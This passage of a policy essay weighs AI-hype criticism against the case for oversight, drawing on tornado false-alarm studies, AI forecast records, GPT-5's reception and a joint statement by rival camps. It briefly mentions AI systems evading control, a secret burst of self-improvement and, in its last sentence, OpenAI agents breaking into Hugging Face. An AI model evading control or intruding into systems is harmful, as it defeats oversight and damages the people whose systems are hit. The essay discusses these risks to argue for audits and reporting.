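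Trump and Sacks dismissed the danger in 2026, but they are not critics of AI hype in the usual sense. They think AI is enormously powerful and that America must win the race to develop it. They oppose new rules partly because they believe the large promises, so an essay arguing that chatbots barely work would hardly help their case. This weakens the claim that sceptics such as Emily Bender help the industry avoid scrutiny. It better supports a narrower claim, that calling the *danger* exaggerated helps people who already oppose regulation. Even that is uncertain, since China and the economy also gave Trump reasons to refuse new rules.

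### What researchers mean by capture

Both sides accuse each other of regulatory capture, but the term can refer to different outcomes. For a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts which outcomes concerned them. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Their main concern was not the outcome Sacks fears, an agency so strict that only the largest companies survive.

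In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and the management of information in 9. These are the impressions of a small group and don't measure how often the tactics succeed, but they fit the record fairly well. Companies won a lighter AI Act in Europe and a voluntary accord in Washington, and no one secured a licensing regime.

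*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI policy is especially exposed to industry influence. The technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, usually the same people they want to regulate. The paper concludes that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may instead give the industry power over the public.

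*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a central government regulator, and adds that the pressure could come from outside the AI industry too. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose from automation, and could press a regulator to keep AI out of their professions. This is a fair warning about agencies, but it does not support leaving the matter to the companies, because Wei and colleagues' experts also described a lack of rules as a form of capture.

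## Can critics expose exaggeration without weakening the case for oversight?

Wrong predictions do damage whether they come from critics of AI hype or from people who warn about AI. If a critic persuades lawmakers that a real danger is imaginary, the lawmakers will have no rule ready when they need one. If someone warns of a disaster that never comes, people may ignore the next warning, which could be correct. Researchers call this second problem the "cry wolf" effect, and much of what they know about it comes from studies of tornado warnings.

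### What false alarms do to later warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. Forecasters track this with a simple ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared places with higher and lower false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. They also concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing more or fewer warnings, because the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

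Casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and surveys that ask people directly have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, although the people interviewed had little idea how many false alarms their county had. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's record of false alarms and how its residents responded to warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they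 would act on a hypothetical warning.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. They paid a large penalty if they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing. People followed the advice less often when the researchers added nine false alarms, which made 38 of 56 recommendations to salt unnecessary, but the effect was moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their compliance and decisions.

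False alarms therefore probably do some harm, but a forecaster may gain more by stating the odds than by warning a little less often. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that compliance with volcano alerts suffers most when people hear each alert as a yes-or-no prediction. The feared eruption of La Soufrière, in Guadeloupe, never came after authorities evacuated the area in 1976, but later opinion held that they had been right to act. The failure to warn people properly before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia in 1985 still draws criticism.

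If someone gives an AI model a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the warning will look like a false alarm 19 times in 20, even if the figure is right. Suppose that person issues ten such warnings about unrelated dangers and no catastrophe happens. If every estimate was correct, the chance of that result was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it is little evidence against the forecaster. If the forecaster had said 50% each time, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would have been about one in a thousand if the estimates were correct, and people would have good reason to stop listening.

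Most audiences do not reason this way. In Carnation, which has had many false alarms, one resident told Nautilus that at the next siren she would probably panic, then wait to find out whether it was real. Something similar may happen with AI, since people still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. But Carnation's residents soon learn whether a siren was a false alarm, while many warnings about AI include no date by which they could be proved false.

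### Forecasts and outcomes

AI forecasts have gone wrong in both directions. Predictions about benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, have often been too cautious. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can always solve. The best model scored 0.5%. By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% when different software connected it to the test, using memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison.

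FrontierMath's hardest tier is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025 and that Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. These changes make the comparison inexact, but they can't explain such a large rise.

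Experts and some sceptics have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with a good record of prediction, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The journalist Max Read, a sceptic, wrote in early 2025 that there was growing evidence that AI's capabilities were improving more slowly.

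Forecasts of rapid AI progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. Its authors have since estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. If those ratios held, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen in February 2029 at the slower pace or August 2028 at the faster one. This calculation is crude because the scenario expects progress to accelerate, and the authors were assessing their own forecast. Even so, a delay of about a year in reaching superintelligence would not reassure regulators much.

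The title also overstated what the authors believed. At publication, three of them gave strong AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025, they had moved those dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In January 2028, a reader who remembers only the title will think all three were wrong.

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by September, as a sceptic recalls in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. When September came, Amodei said this was true at Anthropic, then explained that he meant many teams, not all. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Eight months after the deadline, one of the companies most devoted to AI programming was reporting a figure that could still be below the 90% Amodei had forecast for everyone.

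In this small record, models pass tests sooner than people predict, but passing them takes longer than predicted to change ordinary work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect roughly this pattern. It is also a reason to distrust anyone, on either side, who uses test scores to settle an argument about society. Read concludes, more harshly, that even the cleverest people in the industry have little credibility left when they predict dates. He may be showing the cry-wolf effect himself, since a poor record on dates is not evidence that the systems are safe.

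### What officials made of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had expected a great leap were disappointed. The software that chose a version of the model for each question broke, and customers ran into tight usage limits. They also disliked the model's colder personality so much that OpenAI brought back the previous model, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

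Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. He wrote that the pessimists had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that five American companies were competing closely. He called apocalyptic predictions of job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". An economics blog reposted the argument under the headline *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

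Sacks wrote that AI models were improving strongly and that the situation could change. But his evidence supported a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. A close race is evidence against one company suddenly ruling the world, but a model could still help someone attack a power grid, and five companies with such models could be harder to supervise than one. *AI 2027* had also put its take-off in 2027, so events in August 2025 could hardly refute it.

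Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* links the post to the public's disappointment and predicts that policymakers will treat preparation for advanced AI as less urgent. People had judged the rate of progress by a product launch and a version number. The article points out that GPT-5 was not much bigger than earlier models, so nobody should have expected a leap, and that its performance fell exactly on METR's trend for the length of tasks AI can complete.

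Sacks's response to GPT-5 is the clearest case of an official using disappointment with AI to dismiss fears about it, but any harm to oversight is hard to find. California and New York both enacted laws on frontier developers by the end of 2025. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that December, but Sacks had been calling the fears exaggerated since May, so he was repeating a view that GPT-5 probably did not create.

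### Correct the claim, then name the rule

Gary Marcus usually follows his doubts about AI with a demand for regulation, and he told Casey Newton that even a small chance of being wrong was reason to prepare. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he discusses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei had resisted letting the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Marcus says AI is not yet reliable enough for these uses, and he treats that unreliability as a reason for a safeguard. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, refused Amodei's terms and signed a contract with OpenAI that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

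Marcus suggests that people who warn that AGI is near may share the blame, because they told Washington that language models would change the world, and an official who believes that will want the models at once. If he is right, exaggerated warnings can weaken a safeguard, and critics who correct them help defend it. But he says only that hype may have been part of the reason, and a defence secretary has other reasons to resent a supplier that sets conditions.

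A rule based on a defect may not outlast the defect. If next year's drones make fewer mistakes about targets than soldiers do, the Pentagon could use Marcus's argument to remove the human. The argument is even less suited to surveillance, which becomes more dangerous as the software improves. A critic who wants the rule to last has to give a reason that would still apply to a better model, for example that a person must answer for every decision to kill. Marcus's calls for a dedicated AI regulator and a global treaty are less vulnerable, since neither depends on a particular failure.

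### Treat AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will matter a great deal. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions took time to adopt them. A "normal" technology can still be harmful. As Derek Thompson paraphrases them, it is normal for a new technology to create monopolies that governments have to deal with, as the railways and Standard Oil did, and to go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did.

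They favor resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Against hackers, for instance, that would include giving defenders good AI tools and fixing weak software. They are wary of measures that make sense mainly if superintelligence is coming, such as keeping powerful models in very few hands. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such measures would guard against a threat that did not exist, while concentrating power and making society more fragile.

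The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make irrelevant any calculation of what AI can't do. Resilience depends on learning from failures, as when a city rebuilds after a flood with higher walls, but a large enough failure may leave no one alive to learn from it.

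Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no technical improvement removes the outside obstacles, such as the need to learn from real use. They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this would be more likely if AI did start improving itself. There is some evidence against them in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, where Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This is far from a self-improving loop, but it is movement towards one.

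Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for naming evidence that would change their minds, which few critics of hype or people who warn of doom do in advance. A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* recalls that Narayanan would also significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Their worldview is still hard to combine with that of *AI 2027*. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two is difficult to find.

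### Contest the power behind the claims

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype is bad because it brings about "AI entrenchment", in which the industry gains power and resources, AI spreads rapidly into every sector, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. They think most critics miss this problem when they object that hype is inaccurate and propose to teach people more about the technology. Chowdhary and colleagues instead propose undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and organising enough collective power to pursue something different.

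Blix and Glimmer make a similar case in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, citing visas that the authorities revoked because AI tools had flagged someone's speech. More accurate software would not have helped a student who had said what the tool flagged. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* advises campaigners to start from people's experience of AI and connect it to the power of the largest companies. It lists anger at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project that gutted government agencies, as one opening for campaigners.

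This approach addresses cases where debunking fails because the buyer doesn't care whether the product works. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of campaigns against particular systems, gives it some support. The study shows that people who argue only about technical performance risk letting the institution's own justifications set the terms of the debate. It also shows that even after a court or regulator orders a change, institutions often delay it or carry out only part of it, so campaigners have to treat enforcement as a separate fight.

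The same study found that institutions often begin by denying that any harm occurred or by hiding who was responsible. To overcome that, campaigners need accurate claims, backed by records of what the system did and to whom. A powerful movement can also target the wrong danger, as Senator Merkley did with emotion recognition.

Critics who attack the legitimacy of everyone who promotes AI also risk teaching the public to distrust the people best placed to report what happens inside a developer. Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who supported him came from the industry and thought its product was extremely powerful, so by some definitions they were spreading hype.

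### What the camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by three *AI 2027* authors and both *AI as Normal Technology* authors. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, had attended a workshop in July with members of both camps. Participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

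Both camps thought AI could match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They agreed that strong AGI, meaning systems that can do almost everything the best humans can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions.

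Their shared policies follow from that last point. They want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and at the end of training, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. In the statement, they also ask for protection for independent researchers.

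The measures below make sense under either forecast. The first three are in the Asterisk statement, but liability is not.

| Measure | Why it helps if AI soon improves itself | Why it helps if AI stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows early cases of systems evading control | Shows which products fail, and where |
| Independent audits | Can find a dangerous ability before release | Check the seller's claims |
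| Whistleblower protection | Staff may be the only people who know of a secret leap in ability | Staff often know about defects first |
| Liability | Gives developers a reason to wait, though no company could pay for a catastrophe | Makes the seller pay for ordinary damage |

Some unlikely allies, including David Sacks and Senator Josh Hawley, support liability, but supporters may use the word to mean anything from existing consumer law to a duty to pay for whatever an AI agent does.

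The two camps still disagree about what to do beyond this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help even where training fails to align a system with human values. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will stop working as AI becomes superhuman, and so treats solving alignment as essential. Both camps would want to know about a secret burst of self-improvement, but only the *AI 2027* camp thinks it likely to end in superintelligence. The statement does not endorse a pause, a speed limit or a ban.

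It also leaves out people who, like Chowdhary and colleagues, count AI's rapid spread as part of the harm, because its signatories think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. People who see rapid spread as harmful could still find audits and incident reports useful, since campaigners need evidence that institutions would rather not collect.

### Rewriting a dismissal

Sentences like this invented one were common in August 2025: "GPT-5 still makes things up, so the panic about AI was hype." A critic can write a more useful sentence than that without joining any of these camps.

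The first half of the invented sentence is true. Newcomer gave GPT-5's hallucination rate, or how often it states falsehoods, as 9.6% with web search and 4.5% when it also used its reasoning mode. The second half doesn't follow. *VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, or roughly whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading. The evidence in the invented sentence is about effectiveness, but the conclusion is about valence and trajectory.

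The phrase "the panic" is also ambiguous. It could refer to a prediction of extinction, a warning about hackers or a parent's worry about chatbots, and an error rate is relevant to each in a different way. The mathematician David Bachman recommends asking which claim a critic is answering, who made it and who is supposed to believe it. In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, he complains that his academic colleagues keep answering boasts that nobody around them has made.

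A better version states what was tested, what failed, what remains dangerous and who should check:

In tests of factual accuracy, GPT-5's rate of false statements was 9.6% with web access and 4.5% with reasoning, too high for unsupervised use in a clinic or a court. But it can complete longer software tasks than earlier models, and its error rate doesn't measure its ability to help someone break into a network. Outside evaluators should test that ability and publish the results before OpenAI releases a more capable model.

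This version is equally critical of the product, but it doesn't support the conclusion that AI needs no rules, and readers can accept it without believing in superintelligence. A supporter of GPT-5 could dispute the figures, and a sceptic could dispute the importance of longer software tasks, but they would be arguing about something they could look up. Transformer mentions one such dispute. METR had found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, so a score on software tasks may exaggerate how useful a model is.

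The rewrite is several times as long as the original, so a headline writer would cut everything after the first clause. A shorter version could read, "GPT-5 makes things up, but it's getting better at code, so let outsiders test it."

Some parts of the rewrite will also go out of date sooner than others. A new model could make the error rates obsolete within months, but the question about networks became more pressing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eleven months after GPT-5's release.
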